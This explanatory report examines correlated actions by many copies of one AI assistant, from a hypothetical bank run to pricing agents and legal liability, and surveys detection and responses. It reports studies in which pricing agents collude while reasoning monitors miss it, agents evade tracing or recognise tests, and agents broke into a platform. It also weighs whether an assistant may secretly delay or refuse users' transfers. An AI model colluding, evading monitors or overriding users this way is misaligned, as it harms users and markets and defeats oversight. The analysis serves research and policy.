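Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes how the company wants its model Claude to behave. It contains a few absolute prohibitions, but mostly gives Claude factors to weigh in reaching "holistic judgments about what to do". The company's announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, calls the document the "final authority" on Claude's behavior and says any other training or instruction should be consistent with it.

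The constitution discusses the scale at which Claude operates and warns that copies of one model make highly correlated choices, so consistent mistakes compound. Claude usually cannot check who is writing, so the constitution suggests imagining everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choosing the best policy for the whole group.

This is close to choosing a policy in the sense used here, but the exercise mainly addresses the danger that a few of those people might have bad intentions, and the savers all have good ones. To foresee the run, Claude would also have to ask what would happen if every copy acted on the same answer within an hour.

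The constitution also asks Claude to consider harm to third parties and how many people it would affect. Considering them doesn't make them principals. For example, when Claude negotiates for a user, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing that side's interests.

OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, put more emphasis in its 2025 versions on staying within instructions. It barred the assistant from pursuing goals beyond those that follow from its instructions and from acting as an enforcer of laws or morality. It also limited harmful help and required agents to control the side effects of their actions. Secretly delaying transfers to save a bank would be hard to reconcile with these rules. The assistant would fit them better if it told the user about the danger of a run and then followed the user's decision.

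The two companies' models may differ less than their documents do. *Thoughts on Claude's Constitution*, a post by someone at OpenAI, reports that ChatGPT and Claude gave responses that were "more similar than different" when the author tried the same prompts on both. Neither document sets a threshold for the combined effect of authorized actions, such as the share of a bank's deposits that an assistant may move in a day.

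### What lawyers do with a joint settlement

When a lawyer represents many clients with claims against the same company, the company may offer one sum to settle all the claims. The clients then share an interest in accepting but have conflicting interests in how to divide the money. Under Rule 1.8(g) of the American Bar Association's model rules, which most US states have adopted in some form, the lawyer may not take part in such a settlement unless every client gives informed consent in a signed document. The lawyer must first tell each client about all the claims and what each person would contribute or receive.

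A client cannot easily give up this protection in advance. In 2006 New Jersey's Supreme Court ruled that a group of clients could not agree beforehand to let a majority accept a settlement for everyone. The rule protects a minority from the group, as undivided loyalty would require. Applied literally to the savings assistant, it would require the provider to get signed consent from each of a million users before adopting a policy of holding back.

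The usual alternative for very large groups is a *class action*. A court has to find the settlement fair, and in most claims for money, members can opt out. A provider could similarly have an independent body review its policy and let users opt out. But opting out of a legal settlement does not normally drain the money from those who stay in. If all 300,000 savers with a second account opted out of a policy of restraint, the bank would be no safer than before.

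Lawyers also have rules about clients who compete. A law firm may usually represent two rival businesses in unrelated cases, because a purely economic conflict does not count as disloyalty. This supports letting an assistant shop for two people who want the same fan. But the conflict rules generally treat all the lawyers in a firm as one lawyer, so a firm cannot normally assign one partner to each side of a lawsuit. Kolt raises the possibility that one company's agents might bargain for both buyer and seller. By the lawyers' standard, giving each of them a different copy of the assistant would not remove the conflict.

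### What brokers do with a pooled order

Brokers and investment managers often buy the same share for many clients. They may combine the orders, which can reduce costs, but they then have to decide who gets the shares if there are not enough. US investment advisers generally give every client in a combined order the same average price and divide a partly completed order in proportion to what each client asked for. Under European rules, a firm may combine orders only if this is unlikely to disadvantage any of the clients overall. The firm must also warn clients that combining orders may still work against them in a particular case, and it must follow a written policy for dividing the combined order.

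These rules also work well for purchases. If an assistant bought fans for 100,000 people while the price rose from $40 to $50, it could charge everyone the average price instead of letting the first buyers pay less. In the bank run, it could divide the $2 billion in cash equally among the 300,000 savers who wanted to withdraw. Each would receive about $6,667 immediately, and nobody would gain from having an assistant that ran a few seconds earlier.

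The 700,000 other savers would be no better off, because a fair division among those who leave still uses up all the cash. Brokers' rules govern how a firm treats orders it has received, not how many clients should want to sell. They also assume that the firm handles the orders together, so a provider whose copies of the assistant work separately would have to build a system to combine their orders.

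A trustee comes closer to what the savers need. Kolt notes that a trustee can have a duty to treat several beneficiaries impartially. But a trustee usually manages one shared fund under one set of terms, whereas each saver owns a separate account and may close it at any time.

### Who pays if no instruction was wrong?

Suppose the run costs the 700,000 remaining savers money and the baker loses a credit line. A claim against any one saver who moved a deposit would almost certainly fail. Under agency law, principals can be liable for wrongs their agents commit within their authority, or for choosing or supervising an agent carelessly. But moving one's own deposit is not a wrong, and an ordinary user cannot supervise the other copies of the assistant.

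Legal scholars have concentrated on cases where somebody's AI broke a rule. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an AI for a report on market trends. The AI creates other agents, which reproduce protected material on a huge scale. The user made a lawful request, the developer supplied a general-purpose tool, and no one can sue the software. The paper proposes examining the system's goals, its ability to predict consequences and its safety measures as evidence about the people who built or used it. This would help a court trace the copying, but in the bank run the court would trace 300,000 transfers and find that all of them were lawful.

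The same difficulty limits proposals to identify agents more reliably. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) want the law to connect every AI action to a human principal. They also propose "A-corps", companies that people own and AIs run, which could hold property and be sued. If each saver's assistant had its own A-corp, a court would know who owned each one but would still have no reason to find any of them at fault.

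The provider is a more plausible defendant. Kolt suggests dividing liability according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to repair it. The provider can test how its model responds to a rumour, change the response for every user, and pay far more than any one saver could. Kolt also warns against tying liability too closely to control over an agent's behavior, because companies could then reduce their liability by supervising their agents less.

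The provider might still not be liable under existing law. English and American courts generally do not let people recover purely financial losses caused by a stranger's carelessness, so the baker would probably get nothing. The European Union's new product liability rules cover software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, but they apply to injury, damaged property and lost data, not purely financial losses. The remaining savers have a better argument because, as the provider's customers, they could claim that it broke its contract or a duty of care, although its terms of service might limit what they could recover.

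They would also have to show that the provider could have foreseen the run. A provider that regularly added up its users' transfers would have a record showing it knew about the danger, while one that never did so could claim it hadn't foreseen the run. If courts accepted that excuse, providers would have a reason not to measure the total, so the legal test would have to include what a careful provider should have known.

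## Detection: who can see the total, and from what

What a careful provider should have known depends on what it could see. In the savings case, the information needed to foresee the run was split among the assistant in each account, the provider, the bank and the bank's supervisor.

### What one assistant can work out

A copy of the assistant sees one account and the news. It can still estimate what all the copies will do together:

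expected total = number of similar users × chance that each one acts × size of each act.

It then has to compare the total with the venue's capacity, which for a bank is its cash. With the true figures, the total is 1,000,000 × 0.3 × $10,000 = $3 billion, or 150% of the bank's $2 billion in cash.

The assistant would have to guess some of these figures. It has unusually good evidence about the chance that other copies will act, because they run on the same model. If it is inclined to move the money, copies that have read the same news probably are too, if their users have somewhere to send it. Banks publish their cash holdings, though the latest figure may be months old. The number of similar users is harder to guess unless the provider supplies it. The assistant would expect withdrawals of $200 million, a tenth of the bank's cash, if it assumed 200,000 users and a 10% chance, but $6 billion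 if it assumed a million users and a 60% chance.

An estimate this rough can identify the few requests that deserve a closer look, though it can't predict a run. Suppose 2% of the savers ask the assistant to pay a $40 bill on a given day. The total is $800,000, or 0.04% of the bank's cash. Even if the true total were 30 times higher, it would be only 1.2% of the bank's cash.

The estimate could also make things worse, by giving the assistant a reason to move its own user's money before the cash runs out.

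### What the provider and the bank each see

The provider can count the total directly. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) note in *Visibility into AI Agents* that companies that run agents for users can already see the agents' inputs and outputs. They suggest combining information from many agents and raising a flag when their collective activity passes a threshold. In the savings case, the provider could have kept a running total of transfers out of each bank. If the transfers were evenly spread over the hour, an alarm set at $1 billion would have gone off after 20 minutes, with 20 minutes left before the cash ran out.

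A provider can also test the assistant in advance by showing an invented rumour to 1,000 copies, each with a different user's details, and counting how many try to move the money. This would measure the chance that a copy acts on the rumour to within about three percentage points, without touching a real account.

But the provider sees only its own traffic. If five companies had served the savers equally, each would have counted $600 million, and an alarm set at $1 billion would not have gone off. Some companies supply only the model, while the customer runs the rest of the agent. Such a company sees the text that enters and leaves the model but not what the agent then does in the outside world (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, *Who Owns This Agent?*, 2026).

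The bank sees every withdrawal, whichever provider is behind it, and knows exactly how much cash is left. But it doesn't know which model made the decision or whether 300,000 other customers are about to get the same advice, so it learns the total only as the withdrawals happen.

### What a supervisor can piece together afterwards

A supervisor can ask all of these parties for their records, but combining them takes time. The 2010 crash lasted less than half an hour, but according to the SEC's *Consolidated Audit Trail* (2012), its staff needed nearly five months to reconstruct the orders waiting in the stock market that day. They combined more than 5.3 billion records from four exchanges and still covered only about 90% of the day's orders and trades. They had trouble removing duplicate orders and putting events from different exchanges in the right sequence. The CFTC finished a similar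 analysis of the E-mini alone by early July.

Routine surveillance was also limited because exchanges' records usually named the broker but not the customer. The combined orders of a broker's customers could look like manipulation when nobody was manipulating the market, and a real manipulator's orders could be hidden among other customers' ordinary ones.

The SEC responded in 2012 with a rule requiring exchanges to build a *consolidated audit trail*, one database that follows every order from start to finish and links it to a customer. The SEC had first proposed real-time reporting but settled for reporting by 8 a.m. the next trading day. The database can therefore help explain a crash the next morning, but it can't be relied on to reveal one in progress. It is also expensive, with an initial 2025 budget of about $249 million, according to an SEC notice.

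The order data listed in the rule do not include the model behind a trade. European rules come closer, because since 2018 investment firms have had to identify the algorithm responsible for a trade. But each firm assigns its own codes, so two firms using the same model would appear to use different algorithms.

The American system is changing. The SEC's chairman wrote in a letter published in August that the database no longer collects personally identifiable information (Atkins, 2026, *SEC Chair Says Fundamental Changes Should be Made to CAT*). In November the SEC proposed to take over the database from 29 exchanges and associations. Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) reports that firms would still supply substantially the same trade data, and that the public can comment until 25 January 2027.

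### Measuring correlation without seeing anyone's trades

A database of everyone's trades is a risk to privacy, and a supervisor may not need one to measure correlation. Kohli shows that totals are enough. Each client's daily net trading first goes onto a common scale, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that −2 means an unusually large sale for that client. Every firm then adds up its clients' values. If *S* is the sum for all *N* clients and *r* is their average correlation, the average of *S*² over many days is

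*N* + *N*(*N* − 1)*r*.

Dividing *N*² by the average of *S*² gives the effective number of decision-makers. For 1,000 independent clients, *S*² averages 1,000, so the effective number is 1,000²/1,000 = 1,000. If all of them always act the same way, *S*² averages a million and the effective number is 1. An average of 500,000 means the clients behave like two independent decision-makers.

Firms can even keep their totals secret through *secure aggregation*, a method of adding up numbers without revealing them. Suppose three firms have totals of 40, −10 and 25. Each pair of firms agrees on a secret random number, which one of them adds to its total and the other subtracts. If the secret numbers are 300, 120 and 500, the firms might report 460, 190 and −595. Each figure reveals nothing useful on its own, but the secret numbers cancel out when the figures are added, giving the correct sum of 55.

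Somebody who knew everyone else's trades could still work out a client's trades from the sum, so the system adds random noise to it. The aim is *differential privacy*, meaning the published result would look almost the same with or without any one client. The supervisor knows how much the noise varies and can subtract its average effect from *S*².

The noise has to hide only one client, and a cap on each client's value limits that client's effect on the sum. The noise needed therefore stays the same as the number of clients grows, while the part of the sum that comes from correlated trading increases. If the average correlation is 0.3 and the noise has a standard deviation of 500, Kohli's formula implies that the noise makes the estimate about 21% less precise with 2,000 clients, but only 0.00002% less precise with two million. In Kohli's simulations with the strictest privacy setting, noise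 typically changed the estimate by 0.2% with 100,000 clients and by 0.002% with ten million.

The supervisor also needs many days of data, because even without noise the standard error is still about 9% after 250 trading days. A bigger weakness is that the method detects only correlation that has already appeared. From 99 quiet days of data at the bank, the supervisor could not tell that a rumour would move 300,000 accounts on the hundredth. A provider could find this out in advance by running a test with an invented rumour.

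### Kohli's fragility index

Correlation alone also says little about the size of a crash, because agents that act in perfect unison do little damage if they manage little money. Kohli therefore proposes a *fragility index*, which in simplified form is

price impact × market volatility × √(variability of agents' trading) / (1 − loop gain).

Price impact is how strongly trading moves prices. The variability is the standard deviation of the agents' combined daily net trading, which a supervisor could obtain from the same private totals. The numerator estimates how hard the agents can push the market at once, and the denominator allows for feedback. If the variability quadruples and nothing else changes, the index doubles.

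Kohli tested the index on 240 simulated economies with randomly chosen features, such as the agents' share of the market, the number of providers and the agents' risk rules. Each economy ran for five years. Kohli computed the index from the first half of each run and used it to predict the agents' tail loss in the second half, fitting the prediction to 160 economies and checking it on the other 80. The table compares the results. An *R*² of 1 means a perfect prediction, and 0 means one no better than always guessing the average.

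| Measure from the first half | *R*² on the 80 economies |
|---|---|
| Fragility index | 0.56 |
| Fragility index without loop gain | 0.56 |
| Variability of agents' trading | 0.35 |
| Agents' share of the market | 0.23 |
| Correlation between agents' views | 0.12 |
| Correlation between agents' trades | 0.01 |
| Provider concentration | −0.01 |

The index was off by 39 basis points on average, compared with a median tail loss of 87 basis points. It is accurate enough to tell a fragile market from a robust one, but not to forecast a particular loss.

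The result for provider concentration depends on the earlier assumption that agents' risk rules are the same whichever provider they use. Loop gain added nothing because feedback died out quickly in these economies, so the test is weak evidence about markets where feedback lasts longer. The index uses the same rule for how trades move prices as the simulated economies do, so it would probably predict real losses less well, though nobody can check this yet.

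A supervisor watching ordinary volatility would get almost no warning. In a ten-year simulation, the market's annual volatility was 19.5% without agents and 19.7% when agents managed 15% of the market. Their effect was concentrated in a few bad weeks, which barely change a ten-year average.

### Does the agents' reasoning give them away?

Language models can write out their reasoning before they act, so a regulator might hope to find a plan for high prices there. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) examines how well this reasoning matches what pricing agents do. Nine models set prices for 300 rounds in two-seller markets, and eight of them also did so in three-seller markets. Lee and Park compared the factors each agent claimed to respond to, such as its competitor's price, with the factors that statistically predicted its behavior. They also compared its stated attitude, cooperative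 or competitive, with the prices it set.

Accurately describing the factors behind its prices was no sign that a model priced competitively. With two sellers, GPT-5 had the best score for these descriptions, 0.94 out of 1, yet it earned 56% of the extra profit that a monopoly would bring. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.68 and earned 98%. Llama-3.1 8B scored 0.67 but earned far less than it would have under normal competition. Across all nine models, the score had no statistically significant link to collusion, although nine models are too few to rule one out.

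The study shows that honest reasoning doesn't prove that behavior is harmless, but it doesn't quite establish the stronger claim in the paper's subtitle, that monitoring the reasoning "cannot detect collusion". Nobody tested this by trying to guess from the reasoning which markets had high prices. Claude Sonnet 4.5's stated attitude matched its prices more closely than any other model's, and Lee and Park accept that a regulator could have recognized its coordination from the reasoning alone.

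In a bank run, the reasoning would be even less useful, because each copy could give a truthful and sensible explanation for its own transfer.

Lee and Park suggest two additional checks. A regulator can look for prices that stay above the competitive level, though this requires market data and may not show which agent is responsible. The regulator can also ask an agent how it would respond to a hypothetical price cut. This would help reveal a threat of retaliation, unless the agent recognizes the test and changes its answer.

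### Labels, logs and tracing

An *agent identifier* is a label that an agent attaches to its requests, for example in the header of a message to a bank. Chan and colleagues suggest that the identifier could link to details such as the underlying model, the user and the companies involved. The model's name would be the most useful detail for detecting a bank run, because the bank could see that one model was behind most of its withdrawals.

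*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) also discusses *identity binding*, which ties an agent to a legally recognized person or company. This would help a bank distinguish 300,000 strangers from one investment fund with 300,000 accounts. A trusted intermediary could keep the identity private and reveal it only when necessary, such as for legal action.

*Activity logs* record what an agent received and did. They could show afterwards whether 300,000 copies had all relied on the same article. The logs also reveal a lot about users, so the 2024 paper recommends giving investigators totals instead of individual records where totals are enough. Labels and logs will miss some agents because people can run downloadable models on their own computers.

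Investigators may still be able to trace an agent that has no label. Chocron and colleagues propose placing a distinctive piece of text, such as an unusual reference code, where the agent will read it. The company that supplies the model then searches its logs from that time for the code and finds the account. In their tests, the search found every code they put into a conversation if the agent's owner did not try to evade it.

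An owner can defeat a search that relies on wording by rewording everything before it reaches the model. The researchers therefore also tried combinations of features that survive rewording, such as a caller's mood and topic. With five features per conversation, the search found 96% of the marked conversations and wrongly matched 1.5% of the others. With 10,000 other conversations active, that would be 150 false matches. Owners who knew the list of possible features and rewrote them reduced the success rate to 19%.

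Tracing would have helped in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face could see the attack but not whose agents were carrying it out, while OpenAI separately noticed strange activity in one of its tests. The source became clear only when the two investigations connected. In the savings case, tracing could identify someone who had used an agent to spread the rumour, but tracing the transfers would not reveal a culprit.

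### When everyone is right to sell

Even a perfect count can raise a false alarm. If a company admits to fraud at noon and 10,000 agents sell its shares within five minutes, they look like a herd, but they may all be right to sell. In experiments by Ross and colleagues, shared information could make prices more accurate or push them in the wrong direction, depending on whether it was true.

Harmful episodes are also rare, so most alarms are likely to be false. Suppose a harmful herd forms on one trading day in 1,000, and an alarm always detects it but goes off on 2% of other days. In 1,000 days there will be one correct alarm and about 20 false ones. Noise added to protect privacy can cause more false alarms. When Kohli used the noisy total to trigger a limit on agents' trading, the strictest privacy setting added about 23 false alarms per 100 days with 100,000 clients, but none with ten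 million.

Some further evidence could help to tell a sound reaction from a harmful herd:

| Evidence | Suggests a sound reaction | Suggests a harmful herd | Who could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agents read | Several independent reports | One article and copies of it | Providers, from logs |
| Who else is selling | People and agents on other models | Mostly agents on one model | Venues, from identifiers |
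| What later sellers react to | The original news | The falling price | Providers, from logs |
| What test copies do if the key fact changes | They keep the shares | They sell anyway | Providers |
| What the price does next | It stays low | It soon recovers | Anyone, but only afterwards |

None of these signs is conclusive. In Wang and Saxena's test, models from three companies all sold after reading the same fake headline, so agreement between models does not prove that the news is true. The price is probably the best evidence, but it comes too late to prevent the fall.

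A bank's supervisor has less need to find out whether a rumour is true before acting. In the earlier example, hurried withdrawals cost the savers money overall whether or not the rumour was true, so withdrawals that approach the bank's cash are a reason for alarm in both cases. An exchange does need to know whether sales are well-founded, because if it stops sales that are, the next buyers will pay too much.

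## Responses: what an assistant, a provider or a venue may do

Once somebody notices that withdrawals are approaching the amount of cash a bank holds, the assistant, its provider, the bank or the bank's supervisor can respond. The table lists six responses, from least to most intrusive.

| Response | What it requires somebody to know | What it costs the user | Who authorized it |
|---|---|---|---|
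| Tell the user | That many similar requests are likely | A moment's attention, perhaps needless worry | The user, who expects to be kept informed |
| Ask again before acting | The same | A delay until the user answers | The user, with each answer |
| Vary or stagger execution | Roughly how much the venue can absorb in a day | A later or slightly different transaction | The user, if the instruction leaves the timing open |
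| Cap the total flow | The total across users, and the venue's capacity | A postponed or partly completed order | Nobody, unless users accepted the cap beforehand |
| Refuse | That the action would probably do serious harm | The service, though the user can still act without it | The provider's terms, if they allow it |
| Hand over to the venue or supervisor | Whom to alert, and which data it may share | Control over timing, and some privacy | The law or the venue's rules |

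### Telling the user and asking again

A warning can do harm if, for example, it tells savers that others are leaving the bank and makes them hurry to leave too. In the two-road experiment described earlier, agents that read a warning about other drivers all crowded onto the same road. The researchers later tested mixed groups of 15 agents and 5 people. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* reports that the agents' journeys averaged 80 minutes and the people's 44, so users who had sent those agents would have spent almost twice as long on the road as people who chose for themselves.

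*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) suggests that congestion persisted among its agents because they all received the same correct warning and applied similar rules to it, which kept their choices aligned. In a separate group task, agents that shared an identifier all made the same choice. When each agent had its own random number, the group's losses came close to those of agents choosing independently. A message may therefore work better if it differs between users, for example by giving each saver a different transfer day.

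Asking the user again gives the clearest authorization, because the user approves a specific transfer at a specific moment. But the delay could be long if the user is asleep, and nobody wants to approve every small payment. In the Bank of England speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) called it "unlikely to be realistic" to rely on a human for all agent actions. An assistant could instead ask only when its rough estimate of total withdrawals is large compared with the bank's cash. It would pay a $40 bill without asking but check before emptying an account during a rumour about the bank.

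Even so, all 300,000 savers might answer yes, and the bank would still run out of cash.

### Varying settings and spreading out trades

An assistant can also follow an instruction at a different time from other users' assistants, or with slightly different settings. Kohli tested this in the simulated stock market described earlier, with AI agents managing 5% of the market. Most of the damage in that market comes from automatic rules that make many agents sell at once. The table compares each measure with the standard version, using the same clients and underlying share returns.

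| Measure | Change in tail loss | Change in clients' welfare (percentage points a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten equal providers | 0% (± 5) | +0.03 |
| Strong random noise in agents' views | +12% (± 4) | −2.26 |
| Trades spread over 5 days | −24% (± 6) | +0.40 |
| Trades spread over 10 days | −36% (± 10) | +0.54 |
| Varied risk settings | −52% (± 6) | −0.02 |
| Participation limit | −35% (± 4) | 0.00 |
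| Varied settings, 5-day trades and participation limit | −63% (± 4) | +0.36 |

Once the agents' combined trading passes 20% of a day's volume, the participation limit caps it at 10%. Welfare is the safe annual return that a client would value as much as the risky return they got. The margins of error for welfare are wide, so the simulation shows no measurable loss to clients from the combination but doesn't establish a benefit.

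Adding providers does not vary the risk rules. Noise backfired in Kohli's market because it made agents trade back and forth. With the strongest noise, they traded about 11 times the value of their portfolios each year instead of about once. The random numbers in the group task helped because they split up agents that would otherwise have made the same harmful choice. In Kohli's market, the harmful choice came from the risk rules, and agents still followed the same rules when prices fell, even with noise.

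The best measure depends on which rule makes the agents sell. Kohli tested the two rules separately, with agents managing 10% of the market:

- **Selling when prices swing too much.** Varied settings cut the tail loss by 65%, and spreading trades over five days cut it by 19%. All agents see the same price swings, most of which they did not cause, so slower trading does little to change the signal. If their limits differ, they don't all respond to it on the same day.
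- **Selling after a large loss.** Spreading trades cut the tail loss by 34%. Varied settings cut it by 8%, which is indistinguishable from zero. This rule halves a client's shares at once, so spreading the sale gives buyers time to arrive. The clients already reach the 15% loss at different times because some hold more shares than others.

Kohli's simplified algebra had led to the opposite conclusion. It assumed that agents react only to price changes they cause themselves, and that a sale lowers the price permanently. The right measure therefore depends on how the real market works, which a provider would have to find out before choosing one.

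The combination cut the tail loss by 59% to 70% under 14 alternative assumptions. In the replay of the 2020 crash, with agents managing 10% of the market, it reduced the additional fall from 8.6 percentage points to 2.5, give or take 2.6. These results all come from the same simulated market, which has the limitations described earlier.

Measures that help with one problem can worsen another. When agents had strong views, making their advice more personal reduced crowding into and out of individual shares by 15% but increased the market-wide tail loss by 17%.

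A client who asks an agent to limit losses has probably left the exact settings open, so the agent may vary them within reason. Kohli argues that every client would still have a risk limit. But two clients with the same risk tolerance could get different limits, and one would then lose more than the other in a crash.

### Capping the total

A cap limits the total directly, but a tight one also restricts ordinary trading, so a cap works best as a backstop to other measures. The strictest participation limit in Kohli's simulation cut the tail loss by 59% but was in force on 54% of days. The limit in the table was in force on 15% of days when used alone, and on 0.7% when combined with varied settings and slower trades.

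Agents might also restrain themselves if they considered what would happen if everyone acted as they did. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea with GovSim, a simulation in which five agents share a resource such as a lake with 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately choose how much to catch, then see one another's catches and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons. The stock collapses if it falls below 5 tons. If each agent catches 10 tons, the 50 tons left grow back to 100, but if each catches 15, the 25 tons left grow back to only 50.

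Most of the 15 models tested soon exhausted the resource. The best, GPT-4o, made it last the full 12 months in 53% of runs. The resource lasted four months longer on average when the researchers added a sentence to each agent's memory stating the sustainable limit and warning that the resource would shrink if everyone exceeded that limit. The sentence gave agents both the calculated limit and a reason to think about others, so the experiment cannot show which helped.

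These models are now old, and the effect varied even among them. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the fishing experiment with three runs per setting. GPT-4-turbo and DeepSeek-V3 kept the lake stocked for 12 months with or without the sentence. With it, GPT-4o-mini lasted 12 months instead of one, while two Llama-2 models failed after one month either way. GPT-4o lasted 12 months in both cases, but the sentence raised each agent's catch from 71 tons to 116, out of a possible 120, so knowing the limit can also prevent needless caution.

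Later researchers have asked whether agents can work out the limit themselves. *Theory of Scene* (2026) omits the sentence because it would give agents the reasoning that a coordination method should produce. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) lets newer models make their own rules in a version of GovSim. In one test, runs lasted an average of 10.8 rounds with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 2.8 with Qwen 3.5 Flash. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) describes a similar failure among four agents that share an electricity reserve. Each tries to keep its own supply running, and together they can drain the reserve so far that all of them get less later.

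More capable agents do not reliably solve this problem. According to *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026), whether greater sophistication helps or harms depends on the ratio of the resource's capacity to the number of agents. In the savings case, no copy of the assistant has information about that ratio.

A sentence about the limit might not save the bank either. It would not settle which savers should be among the first 200,000, and it could lead each assistant to try to withdraw before the others. The agents in GovSim also had months to watch one another and negotiate, while the copies of the savings assistant have less than an hour and no contact with one another.

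### Refusing, or letting the venue call a halt

An assistant can easily justify refusing to spread a false rumour, but refusing to move a saver's own money is much harder to justify. A saver who can still use the bank's app is delayed and trusts the assistant less, while one without a working login could lose far more. If one provider serves most of the savers, its refusal would also in effect halt withdrawals without any published rules.

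Exchanges use *circuit breakers*, rules that pause trading when prices fall by a set amount. In the United States, the whole stock market stops for 15 minutes after a fall of 7%, again at 13%, and for the rest of the day at 20%. The exchange needs only the price to apply these rules, and traders accept them when they trade there. In May 2010, the price of E-mini S&P 500 futures steadied soon after a pause of only five seconds.

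Traders who expect a trading halt have a reason to sell before it begins, because they can't sell during it. Economists call this the *magnet effect*. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) found in a mathematical model that volatility rises sharply and trading surges as the market nears the threshold for a halt, which makes a halt more likely. Market data in the paper supported the model's predictions. The US market halted four times in March 2020, and Chen asked in an MIT Sloan article whether such frequent halts were necessary during a major real shock.

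China had the worst experience with a market-wide circuit breaker, which began operating on 4 January 2016. A 5% fall in the main index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. The index hit both thresholds on the first day. It hit them again on 7 January, and the market closed less than half an hour after opening. The authorities suspended the breaker from 8 January.

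*Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concludes that the halts failed to stabilize the market, delayed price adjustment and contributed to volatility. The two thresholds were only two percentage points apart, so after the first halt traders had good reason to sell before the second. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) found a related rush among a small group of shares that hit their daily price ceilings during the collapse. By one measure, the pull of those ceilings grew sixfold as the index came within 3% of the market-wide threshold.

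China's circuit breaker failed, but a review by the MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy found mixed results for circuit breakers in general. Most models find that halts make markets less efficient, but some identify cases where price limits benefit society. The design also matters. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* calculates that triggering a halt by volatility instead of a price level reduces the harmful side effects.

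AI agents could strengthen the magnet effect, because they can constantly monitor the distance to a threshold and copies of one model might all sell at the same distance. A provider that announced it would stop transfers after the first $1 billion would face the same problem, because every saver would want to be in that first billion. Dividing the available money equally, as brokers do with a pooled order, would avoid this.

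### Penalties for pricing agents

Telling shop owners that their agents are keeping prices high may achieve little, because the owners benefit. Garra therefore tested three remedies on DeepSeek-V3.1 agents in the two-seller market described earlier. The table shows prices under both wordings of the instruction, the first stressing profitability and the second mentioning the benefits of undercutting. The competitive price is 1.47.

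| Remedy | Average price, first wording | Average price, second wording |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 1.40 |
| A warning that the market is monitored | 1.58 | 1.45 |
| A hidden penalty for overcharging | 1.51 | 1.43 |
| A third seller that sets random prices | 1.33 | 1.29 |

The penalty grew with the amount and duration of the overcharge and with the estimated chance of detection. Garra subtracted it from the agents' profits without telling them, so they could respond only to the lower profits. The third seller chose random prices around 1.47, which lowered the competitive price for the other two to about 1.38, and both then charged less than that.

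Each average comes from only seven runs with one model. The penalty also depends on knowing the competitive price. Garra could calculate it from the simulation's demand formula, but a real regulator would have to estimate it. Adding a seller requires someone to run another shop.

A larger experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared a written ban with enforced penalties. Two firms each chose how much of two products to make, and they could collude by dividing the market so that each specialized in one. The researchers ran each condition 90 times, using three models separately and in mixed pairs.

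| Condition | Runs with severe collusion |
|---|---|
| No rules | 50.0% |
| A written ban in the agents' instructions | 44.4% |
| Public rules with automatic penalties | 5.6% |

In the last condition, a simple program monitored the firms' output and market shares for signs of collusion. It first issued a warning, then fines of 35% to 100% of a round's profit, and finally a temporary suspension. Firms could return to good standing by competing again. Across the 90 runs, the program issued 303 warnings and 427 fines but only 12 suspensions. The written ban had no reliable effect, and GPT-5 Mini colluded more with it than without it.

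The penalties follow a simple calculation. If *p* is the chance that collusion leads to a penalty, *S* the size of the penalty and Δπ the extra profit from colluding, a firm that cares only about profit has no reason to collude when

*pS* ≥ Δπ.

If dividing the market brings an extra $300 and the chance of a penalty is one in two, the penalty has to be at least $600 to cancel out the gain on average.

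The result probably overstates how well penalties would work elsewhere. The program punished high market shares and specialization, which the researchers also used to measure collusion. A firm might learn to avoid both signs and still keep prices high. Total profits fell by 16%, but part of that drop came from the fines.

Both experiments nevertheless suggest that penalties restrain pricing agents more reliably than instructions do. A venue or public authority can impose such penalties under its rules. A provider is in a more awkward position, because telling every shop's agent to charge $40 would mean setting prices for competitors.

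### Who approved the restraint?

A provider that holds back withdrawals is in the same awkward position. No saver asked it to protect the bank, and the savers never collectively chose to wait. Nobody approved the run, but if the provider coordinated a delay, one company would be deciding for a million people, against the wishes of many of them.

The delay could harm savers. Suppose the provider spreads the 300,000 transfers evenly over five days, the rumour is true, and the supervisor closes the bank after the first day. Using the earlier figures for a true rumour, a saver whose transfer was scheduled for the fifth day would eventually get about $5,740, instead of the $10,000 they would have received without the delay.

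The provider might also have a commercial interest in the bank, and a company that can keep $3 billion in one bank can use the same power against another. If five competing providers agreed to slow withdrawals, they could look like a cartel even if they meant well. A provider that acted alone might only put its own users at the back of the queue.

This is a strong objection to secret or improvised restraint. It is weaker as an argument for doing nothing, because the provider's model also chose the immediate transfers, and savers did not approve their combined effect either. The provider has to pick some response to a rumour, and it needs one that it can justify to the savers who lose by it.

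An assistant could get consent in advance by telling savers, when they give their instructions, that it may spread out transfers if withdrawals threaten a bank's cash, and asking them to accept or decline. A clause buried in the terms of service would be much weaker evidence of permission. But the policy won't protect the bank if the savers with a second account all decline. Savers also can't consent for outsiders such as the baker.

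Published, neutral rules address a different part of the objection. If the provider applies the same formula to every bank and user, outsiders can check that it isn't favouring anyone. But a known threshold can prompt a rush, as experience with circuit breakers shows. Equal division removes much of the reason to rush, but users who want to leave may still move to a provider without such a rule.

If a venue such as a bank imposes the control, providers do not have to agree with one another, because the bank can apply one rule to every customer. But the bank benefits from keeping deposits, and it may have no right to delay money it has promised to pay on demand. An exchange is usually more neutral in a dispute between buyers and sellers.

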